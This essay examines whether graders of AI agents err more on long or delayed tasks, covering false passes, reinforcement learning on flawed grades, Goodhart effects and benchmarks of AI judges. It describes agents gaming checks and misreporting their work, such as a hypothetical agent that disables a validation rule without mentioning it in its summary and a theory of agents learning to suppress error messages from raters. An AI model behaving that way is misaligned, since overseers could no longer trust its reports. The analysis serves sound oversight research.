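# Grading AI work on long tasks and delayed outcomes: does evaluation error grow with the horizon?

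## What it means to grade long work, and why errors matter

An AI agent is a language model that works through software tools. It runs a command or clicks a button, reads what comes back and chooses its next action, until it submits a result. A person or program then grades the result. Benchmarks use these grades to measure what a model can do, and training uses them to change how the model behaves. Both uses depend on the grades being right, and there are reasons to suspect that grading errors are more common when the work is long or its effects arrive late.

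### A two-day migration and a twenty-minute check

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database from an old system to a new one, a job that would take a skilled engineer about two weeks. The agent finishes in two days, after about 4,000 actions, and hands in the new database with a two-page summary of what it did. An employee then has twenty minutes to accept or reject the work, using the summary and a suite of automated tests.

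A *run* is a single attempt by the agent, here from instruction to finished database. Its *trace* is the record of that attempt: the commands, the error messages, any screenshots and any reasoning the model wrote down. The *grader* is whatever assigns the verdict. Here it is a person who relies on a test suite, but it could also be a test suite alone, a proof checker or another language model. A language model used as a grader is called a *judge*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". It also distinguishes what an agent writes from the state it leaves behind. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

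Suppose that, around action 2,700, the new system rejected 300 renewal dates in an unusual format. The agent switched off the rule that rejected them, and the system accepted the dates with day and month swapped. This appears in the trace but not in the summary. The employee has time to read only the summary, and so is working from a *partial trace* that the agent wrote.

A judge might do no better. *trajectory-judge* (2026) investigates whether an off-the-shelf judge can detect faults in an agent's process that don't change its final reply. Much depends on whether the judge can gather its own evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that rely on the material they are given with judges that use tools to look for missing evidence, which in this case could mean querying the new database. The survey finds that the gains from this added checking are uneven.

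The company wants a database that serves it correctly for years. Nobody can measure that in twenty minutes, so the employee relies on *proxies*, things measurable now that stand in for the result that matters. The number of customer records matches, a sample of them opens correctly, and the summary reads well, so the employee accepts the work. But the work is faulty, and accepting faulty work is called a *false pass*. The company finds out at the end of the quarter, when its billing system charges 300 customers on the wrong day. Those charges are a *delayed outcome*, a result that bears on the grade but appears only after the grading.

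A *false fail* is the opposite error, as when the migration is sound but the tests reject it because its dates aren't in the old format. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score was 95% after a researcher fixed the grading bugs and put the model in a less restrictive software setup. Because the setup also changed, the whole difference can't be attributed to bad grading. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, cites false passes in which judges approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

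We can call a grade wrong only by comparing it with a better or later judgment, the *reference verdict*. For the migration, this might come from an engineer who spends a week with the full trace, or from the quarter's invoices. But the engineer can also overlook the swapped dates, and an invoice can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the migration.

Even when reference verdicts are available, the percentage of correct grades can mislead. If 90 of 100 migrations are sound, a grader that accepts all of them is right 90% of the time but catches none of the faulty ones. *Balanced accuracy* averages a grader's accuracy on sound work (here 100%) and its accuracy on faulty work (here 0%). This grader scores 50%, as does any grader that always gives the same answer.

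### Human time, trace length and delay

The migration is "long" in several senses, and people often use the one word for all of them.

A task's *horizon* is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A task that would take that person two weeks has a two-week horizon, however fast the agent works. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, popularised the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. Picking out the shell script from four file names took three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes. Writing graphics-processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. The paper defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length, measured in human working time,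 at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new measurements, warns against reading a time horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because many people could split the work. A grader could split the checking in the same way. That is much harder for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

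*Trace length* is the number of steps in the record. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer through its screen. It describes their traces, which run to hundreds of steps, as hard to judge because they are path-dependent, meaning that what a step achieves depends on the steps before it. *Delay* is the time between the end of the run and when the result that matters appears.

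Each can occur without the others. The graphics-processor task takes a person eight hours, but an agent might write the code in one step, and a grader could time the program and compare its output with the old program's within minutes. An agent looking for one setting in an unfamiliar program may click through menus for 300 steps when a person would need two minutes, and a grader can check the setting as soon as the agent stops. An agent might also edit a single line so that the company keeps its backups for seven days instead of ninety. The edit takes one step and would take a person a minute, but nobody learns that it was a mistake until someone needs a backup from last month.

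The migration combines all three, so a grader's failure on it would not reveal which kind of length was to blame.

### A wrong verdict and an uncertain estimate

The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and a benchmark score based on few runs or few tasks is uncertain even if every verdict is correct. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR cautions that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This caution concerns estimates of ability and does not mean that graders accepted bad work.

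More runs shrink this kind of uncertainty, but they do nothing for wrong verdicts. Let *p* be the true share of sound runs, *a* the share of faulty runs that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of sound runs that it rejects. The pass rate that the grader reports will then tend towards

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If half the runs are sound, and the grader accepts 20% of the faulty ones and rejects 5% of the sound ones, the measured pass rate will be about 57.5% instead of 50%. Increasing the number of independent runs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about five percentage points to half a point, but it doesn't correct the 7.5-point error caused by the grader.

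Such errors can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's collection that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it, and repeating the runs would have produced the same unfair result.

### How grades become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation of a training service that the company is winding down, describes this cycle as "sample, grade, update", and the service trains with the same set of graders that it offers for evaluation. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each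 attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that, of four runs of the migration, one is sound and passes, one has swapped dates and passes, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both passing runs receive +1 and both failing runs −1. The update therefore reinforces switching off the inconvenient rule as strongly as repairing the dates. If the trick passes every time, later batches will contain more of it, whereas on a benchmark this false pass would only make one result wrong.

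The harm from grading errors depends on the kind of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately corrupted the checker. When the checker flipped verdicts at random, or rejected correct answers written in a common format, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same final performance. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning for longer. One model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector with repetitive English words.

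Systematic false passes did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then stopped improving at a middling level, since nearly everything they wrote now earned full marks. When the required word was "python", the models began writing something like a Python program and making up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it began with fewer false passes.

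Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect checker on some of the training steps. Where the models had only stopped improving, using it on one step in ten undid most of the damage. To prevent a collapse, they needed it on every second step. Checking that often would be hard on tasks where a reliable verdict is expensive or arrives months later.

These were toy sums with planted errors, but Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from their 58 studies, that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also report a case in which false passes did little harm. Leaky tests for short programming exercises inflated the training scores, but accuracy on fresh problems did not change and the false passes did not multiply over 800 steps. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and fairly small models. Gupta and Joshi found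 audits of graders for long agent tasks but no study of how those graders' errors affect training, so applying the result to a two-day migration is still an extrapolation.

### Early statements of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this problem "scalable oversight" before the current agents existed. Its example was an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be graded on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training attempt, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that check by sweeping the mess under the rug. The proposed remedy was to give the robot the full evaluation on a small fraction of its attempts and let it learn which quick checks predict that evaluation, and under what conditions.

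In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training one model to predict a user's judgments and using its predictions to reward another. They explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. They supported this with an analogy from computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

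They also stated exceptions. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation. They listed "delayed effects" among the reasons some outcomes are hard for people to evaluate directly, with the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Another example was a fantasy novel, which the user would have to read in full to grade. For such work they suggested AI assistants that summarise the plot or check the grammar, and they left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate. An assistant of this kind might have spotted the disabled rule in the migration's trace, but it could not have read the quarter's invoices on the day of the grading, because they did not yet exist.

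In the LessWrong post *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the concern to whole societies rather than single tasks. He argued that trial and error is powerful for goals people can easily measure over short periods, such as persuading a voter, but of little use for helping that voter work out which candidate would bring about the society the voter wants. He expected machine learning to widen this gap, and proxies such as reported crime to drift away from what they stood for. The post is a forecast and includes no measurements of how often graders err.

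Human review of every action would cost too much, so handing oversight to a cheaper AI judge was "gaining traction rapidly" by 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper also warns that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight, and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

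## How length and delay could each make grades worse

The argument that graders must do worse as agents take on longer work rests on four claims. Longer runs have more places for a fault. People don't increase their reviewing effort in proportion to the work. When results arrive late, graders have to rely on proxies. And when work is long or slow, few runs are checked thoroughly enough to test a grader against. Each claim is plausible, but some could be true while others are false, and not all of them would make a grader less accurate in the ordinary sense.

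### More steps, more chances for a fault

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed treating a task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed and that each have the same chance of failure. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord offered this constant failure rate as a baseline and thought departures from it might be informative.

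In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, with a parameter that equals 1 when the failure rate is constant, and found values of around 0.6 for most AI agents. The difference matters most for long tasks. On a task ten times as long as one an agent completes half the time, the agent would succeed 0.1% of the time if the parameter were 1 and about 6% of the time if it were 0.6.

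An agent's failure rate may not really fall as it works. If some tasks are hard for the agent and others easy, each with its own constant failure rate, the successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The pooled success curve then flattens even though the failure rate doesn't fall within any task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't distinguish this mix of tasks from a falling failure rate. Running the same task repeatedly can help, because it shows how much tasks of equal length differ. On an earlier release of METR's data, Zhao's method gives evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five frontier models. On a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results need assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that a one-hour task behaves like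 the first hour of a longer one.

Whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task is of secondary importance for grading. As long as the rate stays above zero, the same agent will produce fewer sound runs on longer tasks of the same kind. But graders won't necessarily see a larger share of faulty work as agents improve, because newer agents can handle longer tasks. For example, if an older agent has a 50% time horizon of an hour and a newer one has a horizon of a day, about half of each agent's runs will be sound when each is tested at its own horizon.

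### What a pass is worth

A small model shows what more faults do to grades. Suppose that a run has *n* steps, that each is faulty with probability *p* = 0.002, and that one faulty step makes the whole run faulty. The grader catches each fault with probability *d* = 0.8, independently, and never raises a false alarm. A run is sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It passes if the grader catches nothing, which has probability (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The share of passed runs that are faulty is therefore

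1 − ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*))ⁿ.

This comes to about 0.4% for 10 steps, 3.9% for 100 and 33% for 1,000. The grader's skill at spotting a fault is the same at all three lengths.

| Steps in the run | Sound runs | Faulty share of passed runs | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 3.9% | 96.7% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 33.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
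| 5,000 | under 0.01% | 86.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000, grader reads 100 | 13.5% | 84.1% | 28.3% | 58.5% |

Overall accuracy falls to a low of about 92% near 560 steps and then recovers. At 5,000 steps, nearly every run is faulty, with ten faults on average, and the grader almost never misses every fault in a run. It passes only about one run in 3,000, and most of the runs it passes are faulty. So a grader can be right more than 99.9% of the time even when its passes are very weak evidence that a run has no faults.

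Balanced accuracy rises as the runs get longer, because each extra fault in a faulty run gives the grader another chance to reject it. The grader's passes still become less trustworthy, but only because sound runs become rare. Overall accuracy may be good enough for comparing agents on a benchmark, but the share of passed runs that are faulty matters more when training on them, because training reinforces the runs that pass.

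If agents in the model improve as their tasks lengthen, so that *p* falls enough to keep half the runs sound, about 13% of passed runs are faulty at every length.

The values of *d* and *p* are assumptions, and 0.8 may be generous. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tested a checker that recalculates an agent's spreadsheets and looks for discrepancies, and it caught only about a fifth of the faulty tasks. This is a company's study of its own product, and the figure is for whole tasks rather than steps, but setting *d* = 0.2 in the model raises the faulty share at 1,000 steps to 80%. Graders can also raise false alarms. If a grader wrongly objects to one sound step in a thousand, and any objection fails the run, it will reject 63% of sound 1,000-step runs, so balanced accuracy can also fall with length.

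### When nobody reads the whole run

So far the grader has read every step. If it can read only 100 of the 1,000 steps, chosen at random, its chance of catching any given fault drops from 0.8 to 0.08. The share of passed runs that are faulty rises from 33% to about 84%, and balanced accuracy drops to under 60%. If the limit stays at 100 steps, overall accuracy doesn't recover as runs get longer. At 5,000 steps, the grader would still pass about 85% of runs, nearly all of them faulty. In this model, the limit on reading is what makes the grader itself worse.

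*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model that assumes, rather than measures, this limit on reading. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while human time bounds the cost of verifying it.

Code review offers some evidence. Programmers submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which someone else normally reviews before they take effect. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agent-written pull requests attracted less discussion per changed line than human-written ones. In 40% of cases, the only person to examine the change was the developer who invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Yet the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review at all fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026,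 roughly the human baseline. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some of these trends reverse under equally defensible analyses, so I don't think the findings show a steady decline in review effort.

Machines can also do the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only reviewers for 58% of the agent-written pull requests that received a review, compared with 53% of the human-written ones in the same projects. Human reading time then no longer limits the review, but the result depends on whether the machine reviewer notices the machine author's mistakes.

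In principle, grading effort also might not need to grow with length. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study how someone with little time can verify a long computation that relies on many calls to an outside source, such as human judgment. They prove that spot-checks can suffice if the result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. Suppose that a run fails only if at least 1% of its steps are wrong. In a failed run, a grader who recognises a wrong step on sight and reads 300 at random will find one with about 95% probability, whether the run has ten thousand steps or a million. But when the result depends on every answer, as Chen and colleagues explain, the verifier has to check them all. This was true of the database migration, where one disabled rule among 4,000 actions was enough to spoil the result. A grader who read 300 of those actions at random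 would have had a 7.5% chance of seeing it.

In an older proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), two AI systems argue over the computation, so that the number of human judgments the verifier needs ideally doesn't grow with the computation's length. The method assumes that the two systems are about equally able and that one of them is honest. Some results also come with a check that is equally reliable at any length, such as a formal proof that a program verifies line by line.

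### Faults that spread

The step model treats faults as separate, and the grader catches or misses each one once. In real runs, an early mistake often affects later steps, which can make it easier to catch. Suppose a single fault shows up in 20 steps, and the grader, reading a tenth of the run, has an 8% chance of catching it at each one. Its chance of catching the fault at least once is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%, which is enough to offset the loss from skipping 900 steps.

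*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find where the first fault entered. The median was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, so a grader reading it would often have something to find. The agents had the same opportunity, but in 88% of those cases none of them acted on the evidence. The study doesn't show how often a grader who doesn't know the outcome would notice, because a language model did the annotation, it worked only on runs already known to have failed, and many of the runs were only about ten steps long.

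Other faults spread without getting easier to notice. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, describes errors that persist to the end of a run even though no intermediate step looks odd on its own. The swapped dates in the migration are an example, because every later action treats them as ordinary dates.

Measurements of graders are also mixed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that the accuracy of methods for locating the decisive faulty step fell below 15% on long runs. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that, on two benchmarks, pass-or-fail verdicts tended to be more accurate on longer runs. Both findings can hold because a grader can tell that a run went wrong without knowing where.

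*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model, not an established law. One of its examples is a simulated vending business, where capable models make a profit in most runs but every model sometimes gets stuck in a loop and rarely recovers. Such a collapse would be hard to miss. If most long runs either went well or collapsed, grading would be easier than the step model implies, and the hard cases would be the runs that look normal at the end.

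### Choosing by a stand-in

Delay raises a different problem, which reading more of the trace can't solve. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of verification rises in proportion to the wait before the outcome is known. That wait is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the effective wait, because experts can often predict the outcome. But experts are expensive, and in the model their pay can rise faster than the time they save.

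Without such foresight, the grader must use a proxy, and how much worse its choices are depends on *r*, the correlation between the proxy and the true value. Suppose the company has its agent attempt the migration 100 times and keeps the version that scores best on the tests available that day, and that the proxy and the true value are jointly normal. If the company could see the true value, the best of the 100 versions would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. But a version whose proxy score is *x* standard deviations above average has an expected true value only *rx* above average, so selecting by the proxy gives only *r* times that gain. The gain is 2.0 standard deviations when *r* = 0.8 and 1.0 when *r* = 0.4, which means 60% of the available gain is lost in the second case.

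The proxy also overstates how much better the chosen version is. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, the version chosen with *r* = 0.8 will appear 3.1 standard deviations of true value better than average but will be only 2.0 better. With *r* = 0.4, it will appear 6.3 better but will be only 1.0 better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the true gain equals the apparent gain multiplied by *r*², the true value's share of the proxy's variance. The gap would remain even if every score were computed correctly, because choosing the top score favors versions whose scores were raised by noise.

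In this normal case, searching harder by the proxy still helps, but less than it seems to. The same paper found that true reward could fall as proxy reward rose, so noise of this kind can't fully explain what happens in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how the result depends on extreme errors. The harm is mild when errors are normally distributed, but when the distribution has thicker tails, so that very large errors are more common, the expected true value of the selected items can in some cases fall without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the errors average zero.

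*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the usual assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. It finds conditions under which stricter selection keeps raising the true value of the selected items, while the correlation between proxy and true value among those items shrinks to zero. The proxy can thus still help discard bad work after it can no longer rank the best.

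This arithmetic does not include the length of the delay, so it would show grades getting worse with delay only if *r* fell as the wait grew, which has to be measured case by case. A proxy for a result ten years away can be good if people have already compared it with such results, as medical researchers sometimes have. The company's check would be poor, even if made the same afternoon, if it only confirmed that the shortened backup period was active.

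### Agents that learn what the grader sees

In the step model, faults fell at random across read and unread steps. Once an agent is trained on the grades, its faults may no longer be spread at random. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of runs, an algorithm infers from their choices how much they value each run, and the agent learns to maximise the inferred value.

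Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, while the human rater sees only observations such as a log file. The rater uses these to form a belief about what probably happened and estimate how good the run was. When comparing two runs, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably as the difference grows. The learning algorithm treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. If it has unlimited comparisons and what happened fully determines the observations, it learns to reward runs for how good they look to the rater.

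Two failures can result. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best possible agent would, and so looks better. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up some real value to make the rater underestimate its work less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but instead uses the whole hour to show how much work they did.

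Their main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is not the behaviour that is truly best. For any behaviour, let *V* be its average true value and *A* its average apparent value. Let *O* and *U* be the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then *A* − *V* = *O* − *U*. The best-looking behaviour has a higher *A* and a lower *V* than the truly best behaviour, so its *O* − *U* must be higher. Either *O* is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or *U* is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

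In the first example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second package, CUDA, whose installation may fail. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. A rater who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. In simulations of both examples, the agent's behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

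Giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater can see and believes helped in three of the four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, but it doesn't work in every case. A successful CUDA installation looks the same with or without suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the rater would value each. In practice, nobody knows a rater's exact beliefs either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes representing those beliefs with a short list of features of the agent's behaviour, instead of a full history, to make the problem more manageable, but this work is also theoretical.

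Lang and colleagues never vary the length of a run, and their theorem gives no size or frequency for the failures. Their result bears on length only if graders see a smaller share of longer runs, so it depends on the claim about review effort. If that claim holds, the result suggests that the step model is too optimistic. Suppose a grader reads 900 of 1,000 steps. If faults were scattered at random, about 43% of passed runs would be faulty. If training had moved the same faults into the 100 unread steps, about 86% would be.

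The theory also leaves out the agent's direct influence on what the rater sees through what it chooses to report, which would probably make matters worse. It assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, but in the migration, the employee relied on a summary that the agent had written. On the other hand, raters in the theory can't ask questions or open the full log when something looks suspicious, and real raters often can.

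### Too few checked runs

Measuring the grader's errors could address many of these worries. If a company knew that its grader passed 30% of faulty migrations, it could discount the passes accordingly. But the measurement can take too long to be useful. Estimating a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 250 faulty runs with reliable reference verdicts. At 20 minutes per verdict, that is two weeks' work for one person. If each verdict takes an engineer a week with the full trace, the work would take nearly five years, and both the agent and the grader would be obsolete before it was finished.

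Even a trustworthy final result may reveal little about which earlier steps were good or bad. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers processes in which each stage makes good and bad earlier work harder to tell apart, as when a factory pools parts from several batches. If each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal, at most about a fifth remains after 10 stages and about 0.03% after 50. The number of examples needed to identify bad early steps from final results alone therefore grows exponentially with the number of stages in between. Emadi shows that avoiding this requires the number of inspections along the way to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. This result concerns tracing failures to their causes, which is harder than deciding whether the finished work is sound.

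According to Emadi, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step-by-step labels, provided the recorded runs cover well the situations that better agents would meet.

An easier way to get test cases is to make them. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, started with runs known to be correct and made changes known to either preserve or destroy that correctness, then checked whether its grader could tell the difference. This works for runs of any length, provided someone has a correct version. The grader also agreed with 98% of the labels that people had given to a separate 450 runs. I find this the most convincing answer to the shortage of checked runs, but altered runs may not resemble what agents really do, as the paper acknowledges. Testers can plant only the faults they think of, and nobody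 at the company had thought of swapped dates.

Human labels need checking as well. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that an existing benchmark's annotators had marked as successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one of those 8, the agent was supposed to open an item showing a desktop screenshot but opened one showing a phone screenshot.

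When good reference verdicts are scarce, people may check one grader against another that misses the same faults. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of faults, and a run passes only if it satisfies both. If they miss faults independently, together they catch 96%, and the share of passed 1,000-step runs that are faulty falls from 33% to about 8%. If they miss the same faults, the share stays at 33%, and their agreement makes the grades seem more reliable than they are.

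Chen, Wang and Qu raise this possibility for the whole field. Because a single pass or fail gives little information about a long run, developers increasingly train agents on signals that score intermediate steps, and benchmark designers increasingly evaluate agents the same way. Both need a definition of good progress halfway through a task, and their definitions are often similar. If both count "all records imported, no errors" as progress on a migration, training will encourage agents to disable inconvenient rules and the benchmark will record an improvement. The survey calls this "correlated measurement bias" and presents it as a hypothesis, since none of the papers it covers demonstrates it in a particular pair of training signal and benchmark. A proper test would build step-level signals from deliberately different assumptions and compare how they score the same runs, and the survey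 found no study that had done so.

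## Judges reading recordings of more than a hundred steps

An agent that operates a computer through its screen leaves a trace of screenshots and actions, sometimes hundreds of each. Only a few of them may show whether the work is sound. Judges now do much of the work of reading these traces.

AgentRewardBench (2025) was an early comparison of judges with experts, on 1,302 traces of agents using websites. Every judge had a precision below 70%, so more than 30% of the runs it passed were faulty. TRAIL (2025) tested models on debugging traces instead of grading them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer recordings of desktop work, most of which involves two programs.

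### Recordings that look complete

The benchmark has 1,373 items, each an instruction paired with a recording. The recordings come from 166 hours of screen capture on Windows, Linux and macOS. The median item has 121 steps, 83 items have at least 200, and the longest has 358. People carried out all the tasks, so the benchmark tests judges but not agents.

Professional annotators wrote the instructions in closely related pairs and carried out both tasks in each pair. A recording matched with its own instruction counts as a success. Swapping the two instructions produces two failures, in which the annotator competently completed a slightly different task, so the recording itself may show no mistakes. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small model with openly available weights, called nearly every recording a success, whether matched or swapped.

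One 115-step recording shows a person designing a logo in the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP. The instruction asks for a triangular accent, but the person draws a pentagon. They then recolour the shape and export the file as requested, so the job looks finished unless the judge compares the shape with the instruction.

In a second example, the agent completes the requested project-management work in Trello and Slack but also makes an unrequested post to a channel that reaches the whole organisation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected it. Checking only that the requested output exists would miss the extra post.

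A judge can rarely grade a recording from its end alone. Given the instruction and only the final screenshot, Qwen had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the full list of actions but no screenshots, it reached 58%.

### Accuracy on the hard and easy recordings

Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three other models each judged every item eight times. Items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard split, which has 528 items. The other 683 form the easier split.

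| Judge | How it read the recording | Sound runs accepted, hard split | Faulty runs rejected, hard split | Balanced accuracy, hard split | Balanced accuracy, easier split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | all at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | all at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
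| Claude Opus 4.7 | with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | all at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

A judge "with tools" ran inside a program for coding agents, where it could search the action log and open any screenshot. On average, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording, Claude Opus 4.7 about 8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30. The best judge therefore worked from a partial trace, but it could choose where to look, unlike the grader in the step model, which read steps at random.

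Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the hard split by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because judges that received everything at once saw shrunken screenshots, and Qwen's were also merged four to an image. Qwen's score with tools also depended on the program used to run it, with 71.6% in one and 51.2% in another.

Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's runs are sound and the rates in the table apply. GPT-5.5 with tools would pass 41% of the runs, and 12% of those it passed would be faulty. Qwen reading everything at once would pass 66%, and 29% of those would be faulty. The agent's benchmark score would be 9 points too low with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 16 points too high with Qwen. In training, Qwen's leniency would probably do more harm, because the update reinforces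 the runs that the judge passes.

Unrequested actions with harmful side effects were the hardest faults to identify. GPT-5.5 with tools both rejected the run and named the correct type of fault for 78% of runs that missed their main goal, but for only 24% of runs with a harmful side effect. No other judge with tools exceeded 12% on side effects. These figures understate how often the judges rejected runs with side effects, because they leave out rejections that named the wrong type of fault.

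Recordings in the easier and hard splits have similar median lengths, 118 and 122 steps, but Claude Opus 4.7's balanced accuracy differs by almost 19 points between the splits. Length can hardly explain this gap. Some gap was inevitable because the splits were defined by other judges' errors. Lù and colleagues don't report accuracy by number of steps. Their results show that judges make many errors on some long recordings, but not that length causes those errors.

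The benchmark consists of near misses. It leaves out loops, crashes and gradual drift, some of which would be easier to spot, so its percentages aren't estimates of how judges would do on ordinary agent runs.

### Agents that claim to have finished

Real agents also describe their own work, and judges tend to believe them. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 agent runs of up to 100 steps. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, but by default saw only the last five screenshots. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of runs. Across all judges, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one, and in two-thirds of all errors the judge accepted an incomplete task.

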